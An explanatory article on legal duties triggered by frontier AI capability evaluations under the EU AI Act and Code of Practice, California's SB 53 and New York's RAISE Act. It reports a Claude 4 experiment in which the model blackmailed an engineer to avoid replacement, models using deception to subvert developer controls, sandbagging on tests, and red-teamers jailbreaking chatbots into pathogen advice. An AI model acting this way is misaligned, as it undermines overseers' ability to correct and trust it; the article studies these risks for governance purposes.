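# Legal duties triggered by the results of frontier AI capability evaluations

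## What is a capability evaluation, and how can a law depend on one?

A capability evaluation is a test of what an artificial intelligence model can do. Developers test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. For years, developers could largely decide for themselves what to do with the results. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of these models since 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 has done so since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027.

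Legislators care about the tests because nobody specifies in advance what a frontier model will be able to do. A developer trains it on broad data, and the same model may then translate a contract, debug a program and explain how a virus spreads. Some of its abilities surprise its developers. Someone has to test the model to learn whether it can, for example, find an unknown flaw in banking software.

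### Kinds of evaluation

The cheapest way to measure a capability is with a set of questions. MMLU-Pro, for example, consists of exam questions from many academic subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) counts it among the relatively mature measures of general ability. Question sets on dangerous subjects work the same way. They are quick and repeatable, but good answers to virology questions show only that a model knows virology, not that it can help someone do the laboratory work.

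Agent tasks test more directly what a model can do. The tester gives the model tools, such as a command line, and a goal that takes many steps to reach. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of such tasks to find how long a task takes them when a model succeeds at it in half its attempts. In the 2025 results that Vanschoren cites, this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. At that rate, tasks may become too easy to be informative within a year.

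In red-teaming, people act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from a model despite its safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, describes a classroom exercise at MIT. Students tested whether chatbots could help people without special training create a pandemic pathogen. Within an hour, the students had got around the safeguards, and the chatbots had suggested four candidate pathogens and given advice on how to obtain and spread them.

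That is alarming, but the exercise had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how far the same students would have got with a search engine. A human uplift study adds that comparison. For the MIT exercise, this would mean dividing the class at random, giving both halves the same task but only one half the chatbot, and having experts score the plans without knowing which half wrote them. If, to use invented numbers, 12 of 50 students with the chatbot and 10 of 50 without it produced a workable plan, the uplift would be four percentage points, which could easily be chance. Studies like this are slow because they need human participants, but they come closest to measuring the risk that the American statutes cover. Both statutes exclude from "catastrophic risk" any danger from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

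### Elicitation, thresholds and safety frameworks

A score records what a model did under particular conditions. The same model may do much better with better prompts, more tools, more attempts or some further training. Bringing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. Poor elicitation is a problem for a law that relies on scores, because a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that it was tested poorly. A developer that faces heavier duties after a high score also has a reason to put less effort into elicitation. Vanschoren lists strategic underperformance by providers among the things that standard test procedures would have to prevent.

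A developer uses test results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, which is the level of capability at which the developer's own rules or a law call for action. One example is the ability to give a novice substantial help in making a known biological weapon. No test measures that ability directly, so the developer has to infer it from several results. A safety framework is the developer's written rules on which tests to run, where the thresholds lie and which safeguards to apply when a model reaches them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote one before any statute required it, and each chose its own thresholds.

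### Five ways to attach a duty

Suppose a developer trains a model that does well on a test of hacking ability. Whether a legal duty follows depends on the statute's trigger. Current laws use five different triggers.

1. Training compute, meaning the number of calculations that went into training. Article 51(2) of the AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The hacking test is irrelevant to this presumption.

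2. A test result directly. Article 51(1)(a) classifies a model as one with systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models) if it has high-impact capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies", benchmarks included. In principle a good enough result brings a model under the law whatever its training took.

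3. A threshold in the developer's own framework. Under section 22757.12(a) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes its thresholds and how it applies safeguards based on the results, and it must then comply with that framework. If the hacking score crosses the line that the developer drew, the developer owes whatever it promised to do at that line.

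4. The act of testing. Section 22757.12(c)(2) of the same law obliges a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, with their results, when it deploys a new frontier model. A reassuring result triggers this duty as much as a worrying one.

5. An incident. Section 1422 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, for example a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

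In both states, a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls can count as an incident, but only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A developer that elicits deception in such an evaluation must summarise the result. If the same behaviour occurs in ordinary use and shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it as an incident by a deadline.

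### Which models the laws cover

Laws about dangerous capabilities mostly apply whether or not a model has shown such capabilities. In California and New York, coverage depends on training compute and revenue, not test results. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

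A developer's revenue, rather than the outcome of a test, determines whether it must publish its test results. A developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations and revenues of $400 million must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but it need not publish a framework or any test results.

An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as

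C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes out at about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European mark and below the American one. Later training counts too. Both states add fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, so a developer that spends 9 × 10^25 operations at first and 2 × 10^25 afterwards has a frontier model. The EU also has a lower mark for counting as a general-purpose model in the first place, which SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) gives as 10^23 operations together with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text.

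In the EU, the legal criterion is capability, and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. As Vanschoren explains, the Act treats a model's capabilities as high-impact if they are at least equal to those of the leading models. That threshold changes as those models improve, and Article 51 names no benchmark or pass score. In practice, a provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) will therefore usually go by the compute calculation.

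According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion or of learning that it will. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the notice must include a compute estimate and the method used to produce it. The provider may also argue that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the classification stands.

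Here a provider can use evaluations to argue that its model should be exempt. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the provider has to argue from the model's capabilities, and low scores on rigorous tests would be the natural evidence. But the burden of proof lies with the provider, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) points out, and the duty to notify may arise before training is complete. The provider would then have no finished model to test and would have to argue from forecasts, smaller models or an unfinished version. It isn't obvious that any of these would persuade a regulator.

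A model can also come under the EU rules because of its capabilities. The Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a summary of these criteria: the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost or time of training, the energy used, benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, and its reach in the EU market, measured by registered end users or by at least 10,000 registered business users. A model trained with 10^24 operations that did remarkably well on tests of biological or hacking skill could therefore come under the EU rules, but it would not come under California's or New York's. A provider may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after at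 least six months and only for new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it treats as carrying systemic risk and keep it current.

### Why compute, and what might replace it

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) justifies the 10^25 figure on the grounds that it captures the most advanced models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains the underlying assumption that progress has come mostly from scaling, and that frontier models are therefore generally the ones trained with the most compute.

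Section 22757.14 of SB 53 lists criteria for a good definition of coverage. A developer should be able to tell before training or deployment whether the law will apply to it, the determination should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it. Compute meets the first two criteria well and the third tolerably, since large training runs need large data centres. Test results meet all three poorly because they arrive after the model exists, they depend on how testers draw out the model's capabilities, and the developer usually runs the tests itself. A law that used test results to decide coverage would also have to make every developer test its models to find out whether it was required to test them, and the California findings expressly mention not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

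The objection to a compute threshold is that compute measures effort rather than danger. Governor Gavin Newsom of California raised it in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, and that a law aimed at size could give the public a false sense of security. The committee partly agrees in its analysis of SB 53, noting that a model capable of catastrophic harm may need less compute as training becomes more efficient. That seems right, and it means that a fixed threshold becomes a worse proxy for danger over time. Some dangerous models will fall below it, and more and more models that are well behind the best will sit above it.

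The laws differ in how quickly they can be changed. The Commission can change the EU thresholds itself through delegated acts. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General use regulations to redefine who the bill covered, but the version that passed only requires the state's Department of Technology to send the Legislature recommendations every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services must report annually from January 2028 and may recommend changes to the Act.

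Vanschoren proposes a more ambitious "dual-trigger" framework for the EU. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study as the work of an outside expert, not as its own position or the Commission's. One trigger would be high general capability, measured by benchmarks. The other would be a demonstrated propensity for harm, meaning that a model tends to act harmfully and is not just able to. In one experiment that the California committee describes, researchers let a Claude 4 model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model responded with blackmail. This illustrates propensity because the model made the threat without being asked, while any competent language model is able to write a threatening letter.

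To keep costs down, Vanschoren suggests two tiers of testing. The first would screen every general-purpose model with a set of capability benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a minimum level, and models meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnostics, would then undergo targeted tests for risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. A group of experts would set the minimum level, and the authorities would update the benchmarks about every six months.

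This design may miss some of the models that the second trigger is meant to catch. Vanschoren's main argument for that trigger is that a model can fall short of the frontier in general ability and still help with a nuclear attack or a cyberattack. Yet such a model could fall below the minimum level, raise no flag for manipulation or loss of control, and leave the process before anyone had tested it on weapons. Much depends on how low the experts set the minimum, and setting it low costs money. The available tests are also limited. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many of them cover very narrow points, and he describes the testing of manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage, whereas regulators can already use compute as a trigger, though a crude one.

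### From company policy to statute

The first safety frameworks were voluntary. SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024, would have made them a legal requirement for models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess a model before release, keep the ability to shut it down and hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad enough finding would have blocked release.

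After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, which favoured transparency in its June 2025 report, and SB 53 follows that report. Committee amendments in July 2025 added the duty to disclose capability thresholds. They also added a requirement for annual third-party audits from 2030, but this was removed from the final text, which only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

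New York softened its bill in a similar way. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* reports that the version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would follow, and those amendments replaced most of the text with California's and dropped the ban. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, lists the compute threshold among the changes. This appears to be a mistake. The amendments added the revenue test, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the 2025 version already had the 10^26 figure, coupled with a training cost of $100 million.

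So neither American statute now forbids a release because of a test result alone. A developer can still bind itself to hold a model back by writing that commitment into its framework. The EU's closest equivalent to a general rule against such releases is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. The code's signatories agree to go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The EU dates in the table come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

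| Place | Rule | Covers | Status in December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models with high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 operations) and models that the Commission designates | In force | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026; models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
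| EU | Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Providers of such models that sign it | Voluntary | Published July 2025 |
| California | SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Enacted, not yet in force | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
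| Illinois | Audits of developers | See "Who checks the developers' evaluations?" | See the same section | See the same section |

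## What must a provider do in the EU when a test shows a dangerous capability?

The binding rule in the EU is Article 55(1) of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. It gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties. The provider must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking it as an adversary would and documenting the results. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

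If a provider finds that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks, it may have to reduce the risk before release, because the duty to mitigate in Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the article doesn't specify how far the provider has to reduce the risk. It doesn't forbid the sale of a model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test, and it names none of the "standardised protocols" that providers must follow when they test their models.

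Most of the missing detail is in the Code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments, divided into numbered measures that cover the steps from a provider's early tests to its decision about release.

### The Code's legal status

Providers do not have to sign the Code. The European Commission writes in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet those they already have under the Act. According to the Code's stated objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

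Under Article 55(2), a provider gains a presumption of compliance by meeting a European harmonised standard, a technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists for these duties, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission may still find the demonstration inadequate. Some accounts overstate the Code's effect. For example, UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, tells providers that adhering to the Code should bring them a presumption of compliance.

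Signatories mainly gain a simpler relationship with the regulator. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. The AI Office also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That year ended when enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

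Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission had listed 28 in April. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which is the chapter relevant here. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published.

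A provider that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55(1). It has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its FAQ, the Commission says it expects such a provider to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code's measures. The provider may also face more requests for information and model access, since the Office knows less about what it does. Meta refused to sign, so if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, it may have to explain how its measures compare with the Code's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models, which makes it relevant to signatories and non-signatories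 alike.

A signatory may withdraw at any time, but withdrawing would probably not let a provider avoid acting on an alarming test result. The provider would still have to mitigate the risk under Article 55 and explain to the AI Office why its remaining measures were good enough without the rule it had abandoned.

### Light tests and the full assessment

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to first have a safety framework. The framework must describe and justify when the provider will test a model during development, the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and how it will use them. It must also outline the safeguards for each capability tier and estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The provider must approve the framework no later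 than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

Under Measure 1.2, the provider then runs "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points throughout the model's life. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, or the tools the model can use. For example, a provider might run a short automated set of hacking tasks after every month of training, and again before connecting the model to the internet. These tests don't have to meet the quality standards in the Code's Appendix 3, so the provider can repeat them often. Depending on the results, the provider broadens or deepens its assessment, or starts a full one.

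The provider must complete a full assessment before the model goes on the market, even if the light tests were reassuring. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process, starting with identifying the risks, although it can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

A provider may use a powerful model internally for months before selling access to it, and the Code sets no fixed date for a full assessment during that period. The rule on acceptable risk also covers development and internal use, but the provider may be applying it based on little more than light tests.

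### The four risks every signatory must assess

The Code specifies four systemic risks that a provider must always include in a full assessment:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance because a model makes it much easier for a malicious person to obtain or use such a weapon.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
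- Cyber offence, meaning large-scale and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues list many examples, from major accidents to the concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the provider must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, gather outside information such as forecasts and records of past incidents, and test the model. It uses all of this to estimate how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate may be a range of percentages and euros, or a word such as "moderate".

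A provider can weigh a test score against other evidence when it judges a model's risk. For example, if a model does well on hacking tasks but outside evidence shows that criminals already have free tools of the same quality, the provider could reasonably judge that the model adds little risk. This discretion also lets a provider explain away an inconvenient score, though it must report its reasoning.

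The Code interprets the Act's term "standardised protocols" loosely. It gives question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations as examples of acceptable methods, and the provider chooses those that suit the model and the risk. The provider must also include some open-ended testing, in which testers look for capabilities that nobody anticipated.

### Tiers and the safety margin

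Measure 4.1 covers how a provider turns test results into decisions. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define tiers (the report's "thresholds") in terms of what the model can do. It may also include other elements, such as the model's propensities. The tiers must be measurable, so "completes half the tasks in this set" would qualify, but "able to give serious help to hackers" would hardly be enough by itself. For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

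At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. Otherwise, a provider's newest model could already have passed every tier in the framework, and no further gain in ability would require a response. The condition doesn't stop a provider from passing one tier after another, but the provider must keep defining the next one and say in advance, at least in outline, which safeguards that tier will require.

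Reaching a tier doesn't automatically make the risk unacceptable. The provider has to describe how it uses its tiers to decide whether risks are acceptable, and to justify how this keeps each risk and the overall risk acceptable. A typical framework might treat the risk from a model above a cyber tier as acceptable only if the model has strong filters and restricted access.

The provider must also leave a safety margin when it applies its criteria. Samwald and colleagues give no figure. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and take account of three sources of error:

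- The model may improve after the assessment, for instance because users find better ways to employ it.
- The assessment may be wrong. The testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, and similar assessments may have a poor record.
- The safeguards may fail, because someone circumvents them or switches them off.

A provider with weak evidence should therefore use a wider margin. This gives providers some reason to test well, since a rigorous evaluation can justify a narrower margin and allow a release that a sloppy evaluation would not. The incentive works only if someone checks that the margin fits the evidence.

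### What follows when the risk is too high

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may "only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before it proceeds. The Code lists three things in particular:

1. The provider keeps the model off the market, restricts it, withdraws it or recalls it, as necessary. A restriction can be as mild as a change to the licence or the terms of use.
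2. It adds safety or security measures.
3. It goes through another round of identifying and analysing the risks and deciding whether they are acceptable.

The safeguards can be filters on the model's inputs and outputs, further training to make it refuse certain requests, or access limited to vetted users. They must withstand attempts to break them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Once the new round shows that the remaining risk is acceptable, the provider can proceed.

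So a dangerous capability delays or narrows a release under the Code, and it stops the release only if the provider can't find adequate safeguards. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Read literally, her statement is stricter than the Code, because it would rule out the restricted releases that Measure 4.2 permits. It broadly fits the Code if she meant a company that advertises the danger and sells the system anyway.

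Someone who steals the model's parameters can run the model without the provider's filters or access restrictions. Commitment 6 therefore requires the provider to name the attackers against whom it will protect the model. These must include hostile insiders and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good equipment. When deciding which attackers to name, the provider must consider the current and expected capabilities of its models.

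Measure 6.2 lets the provider introduce the required protections in stages as the model's capabilities grow. These protections include encryption of the parameters, a register of every copy, tight limits on how many people have access, and checks on staff. A high score on a hacking or biology test is a reason to move to the next stage sooner. Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

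### The Model Report

The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes the model, how the provider trained it, which versions it will offer and how it is meant to behave. The core of the report is a detailed justification, required by Measure 7.2, of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

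Under Measure 7.3, a provider must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, not only the favourable ones. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where possible, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. A filter can make a capable model look harmless in a test, and this comparison shows the Office how much depends on the filter.

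For each relevant evaluation, the provider attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, along with any particular run that matters for understanding a risk. The Office can ask for a larger sample. The samples can reveal problems that make a low score unreliable, such as the model repeatedly refusing the task or a software fault ending its attempts early, but five are too few to show how often the model succeeds.

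Measures 7.4 and 7.5 add any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, along with developments that could change the overall risk, such as a much cheaper training method. Smaller companies may give less detail.

The report is due by the time the provider places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version needs to contain only the justification and any changes in the general risk picture (Measures 7.2 and 7.5). A model could therefore be in use for about three weeks before the Office sees the detailed test results that Measure 7.3 requires.

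The Model Report is confidential. A signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is an example of the corresponding summary for a safety framework. It covers all four specified risks and also serves as OpenAI's framework under California law. When OpenAI published it in May 2026, the company wrote that its older Preparedness Framework, a company policy, remained the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

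After release, Measure 7.6 requires an update whenever the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds up. Samwald and colleagues give these examples:

- A condition that the provider itself named in the report has come about.
- The model's abilities have changed or are about to change, through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into new kinds of systems.
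- There has been a serious incident or a near miss with this model or a similar one.
- New findings cast doubt on the earlier tests, or much better tests have become available.

The last two examples mean that a provider may have to reopen its assessment even if its own model has not changed. Either another company's accident or a new elicitation method that reveals abilities the provider's testers missed can be enough.

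Each update to a model's report requires a new full assessment. If the provider is updating the report because it deliberately changed the model, it must finish the assessment and the update before it offers the changed model. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish them. A provider must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already passed an assessment. The provider must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

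### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A provider has 200 hacking tasks, each of which requires a model to break into a simulated company network. Under the provider's framework, a model reaches a cyber tier if it succeeds at 50% of the tasks. The provider must then filter requests for attacks, give only vetted security firms access to the model's full hacking ability, and control copies of its parameters more strictly.

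The provider uses a safety margin of 15 percentage points and explains it as the sum of three parts: 7 points for chance, 5 for elicitation that a determined attacker might improve on, and 3 for gains after the assessment. The first part follows from the number of tasks. If a model succeeds at a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.38 and n = 200, this comes to about 3.4 percentage points. Roughly twice that, or 7 points, covers the usual 95% range. The other two parts are judgements.

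During training, the provider runs a light test of 30 tasks at each trigger point. The model solves 3 of them at one point and 8 at the next. The provider then begins a full cyber assessment before training ends. The model completes 76 of its 200 tasks, or 38%.

The measured score of 38% is below the 50% tier, but adding the provider's 15-point margin brings it to 53%, so the provider has to treat the model as having reached the tier. With this margin, the provider has to act on any score of 35% or higher.

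None of the three safeguards is ready, so under this framework the risk is not acceptable and the provider can't release the model as planned. It may hold the model back, or offer it in a restricted form if it can show that this is acceptable. It must also decide whether further training is acceptable, because Measure 4.2 applies to development too. The provider chooses to postpone the release. It builds the filters, sets up a vetting process, and cuts the number of employees who can copy the parameters.

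The provider then assesses the risk again, this time measuring how much of the model's dangerous ability an attacker can still use. Repeating the original test wouldn't show this, because the filters haven't changed what the underlying model can do, and the score would again be about 38%. Instead, red-teamers attack the protected version for several weeks and get it to complete 8 of the 200 tasks, or 4%. The provider allows for the possibility that real attackers will do better, concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable, and releases the model.

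The provider's Model Report must include both the 38% and the 4%, the calculation of the margin, the elicitation methods and at least five random samples from each evaluation. The provider states in advance that its justification would fail if somebody published a jailbreak that reliably defeats the filters. If that happens two months later, the provider must reassess and update the report, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime.

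Suppose instead that nothing goes wrong, but the provider wants to give the model more computing time per answer. In tests, the upgraded model completes 104 of the 200 tasks, or 52%. The provider must finish a new assessment and a new report before it offers the upgrade. It also needs a higher tier, perhaps at 75%, because the model has now passed the 50% tier even without counting the margin. It is unclear whether the provider already needed the higher tier when the model scored 38%. The Code requires one tier that the model hasn't reached, but it doesn't specify whether the margin counts in deciding whether the model has reached a tier.

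### Is Measure 4.2 a binding gate?

Measure 4.2 formally bars a provider from going ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but the provider itself sets the tier and the margin and decides whether the risks are acceptable. In the example, a small change to any one of the numbers would have removed the duty to act.

| Invented case | Tier | Margin | Measured score | Score plus margin | Treated as reaching the tier? |
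|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 15 points | 38% | 53% | Yes |
| Narrower margin | 50% | 10 points | 38% | 48% | No |
| Higher tier | 55% | 15 points | 38% | 53% | No |
| Weaker elicitation | 50% | 15 points | 34% | 49% | No |

Reasonable experts could defend a margin of 10 points or a tier at 55%, and a team with less time to improve its prompts could get a score four points lower.

However, a provider can't hide such changes. It must justify its tiers in the framework and its margin in the Model Report, and describe how it elicited the model's capabilities. If it moves a tier after a bad result, Measure 1.3 requires a dated change log entry explaining how and why. The AI Office would then see the old tier, the new tier and the test result. A provider that wanted a lenient tier would do better to set it before the first test, because the Office would then have to challenge the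 tier on its merits.

Martino Lena thinks the Office is badly placed for that argument. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), she writes that it enforces against definitions it has little power over, and that nobody compels providers to disclose, as decisions, choices such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. Her description of the Office's position seems right, but she overstates the lack of disclosure duties for signatories. The Code obliges them to justify their acceptance criteria, describe how they decided to proceed and keep track of their key decisions in case the Office asks. But only the Office sees most of this, so outside experts can't easily compare providers' choices.

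A provider can also produce the right documents without making its model safe. METR (2025) published a template for a safety framework that draws mainly on the Code, and warned that it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company that filled in such a template would have tiers and a procedure, but the tiers might still be set at the wrong levels.

The AI Office does not approve a model before release, as a regulator does with a medicine. By then it may have had the framework for only about a week, and it receives the Model Report at release or later. The Office can still question the provider's judgement afterwards. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, dealt partly with model safety, independent external evaluations and monitoring after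 release. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission confirmed that it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases.

How easily the Commission can enforce this condition on release therefore depends on what the provider did wrong. If the provider's own framework shows that a risk is unacceptable and it releases the model anyway, the Commission can use the framework as evidence. If the provider has set a risk tier too high, the Commission has to show that the tier was not "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" partly by reference to best practice, which they define as the methods that providers of such models accept as best at the time. A provider whose tiers resemble those of its competitors would have a reasonable defence, even if all of them had set their tiers too high. The Commission could answer that the Act's duty to mitigate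 systemic risk doesn't depend on industry norms, but it would have to prove its case on technical grounds while the model was already on the market.

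## What do California and New York require of a developer that has tested its model?

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to write its own rules on testing and follow them. It does not require the developer to leave a safety margin when interpreting its tests, or to find the risks acceptable before going ahead with a model, both of which the EU's Code requires of its signatories. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same design as SB 53 with some additions.

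### How a company policy becomes binding

Under section 22757.12(a) of SB 53, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. Four of them concern tests:

- defining and assessing the thresholds that the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
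- applying safeguards based on the results of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and the adequacy of the safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.

The other six matters are technical standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, responses to incidents, internal governance, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight.

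Because the law requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework, a developer that releases a model above its threshold without the safeguards it promised now breaks the law as well as its own policy, and California's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty. When frameworks were voluntary, a company that ignored its own mainly risked bad publicity.

How much California's Attorney General can enforce depends on the wording of the developer's framework. A court can check whether a developer kept a promise such as "We will not release such a model without filters," whereas "We would expect to consider stronger safeguards" commits the developer to almost nothing. SB 53 therefore gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer vaguer wording. The EU's Code has the opposite effect because it requires measurable tiers. If a developer uses one framework for both the Code and California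 law, as OpenAI does, the Attorney General may have firmer commitments to enforce than SB 53 alone would have produced.

SB 53 doesn't prescribe a test, set a threshold or regulate elicitation. A developer could test for biological risk with a set of questions or with a human uplift study. It could set its threshold at modest help for novices, or only at help that would impress a trained virologist. And since the law doesn't expressly forbid any release, the developer may review a worrying result, judge its safeguards adequate and release the model.

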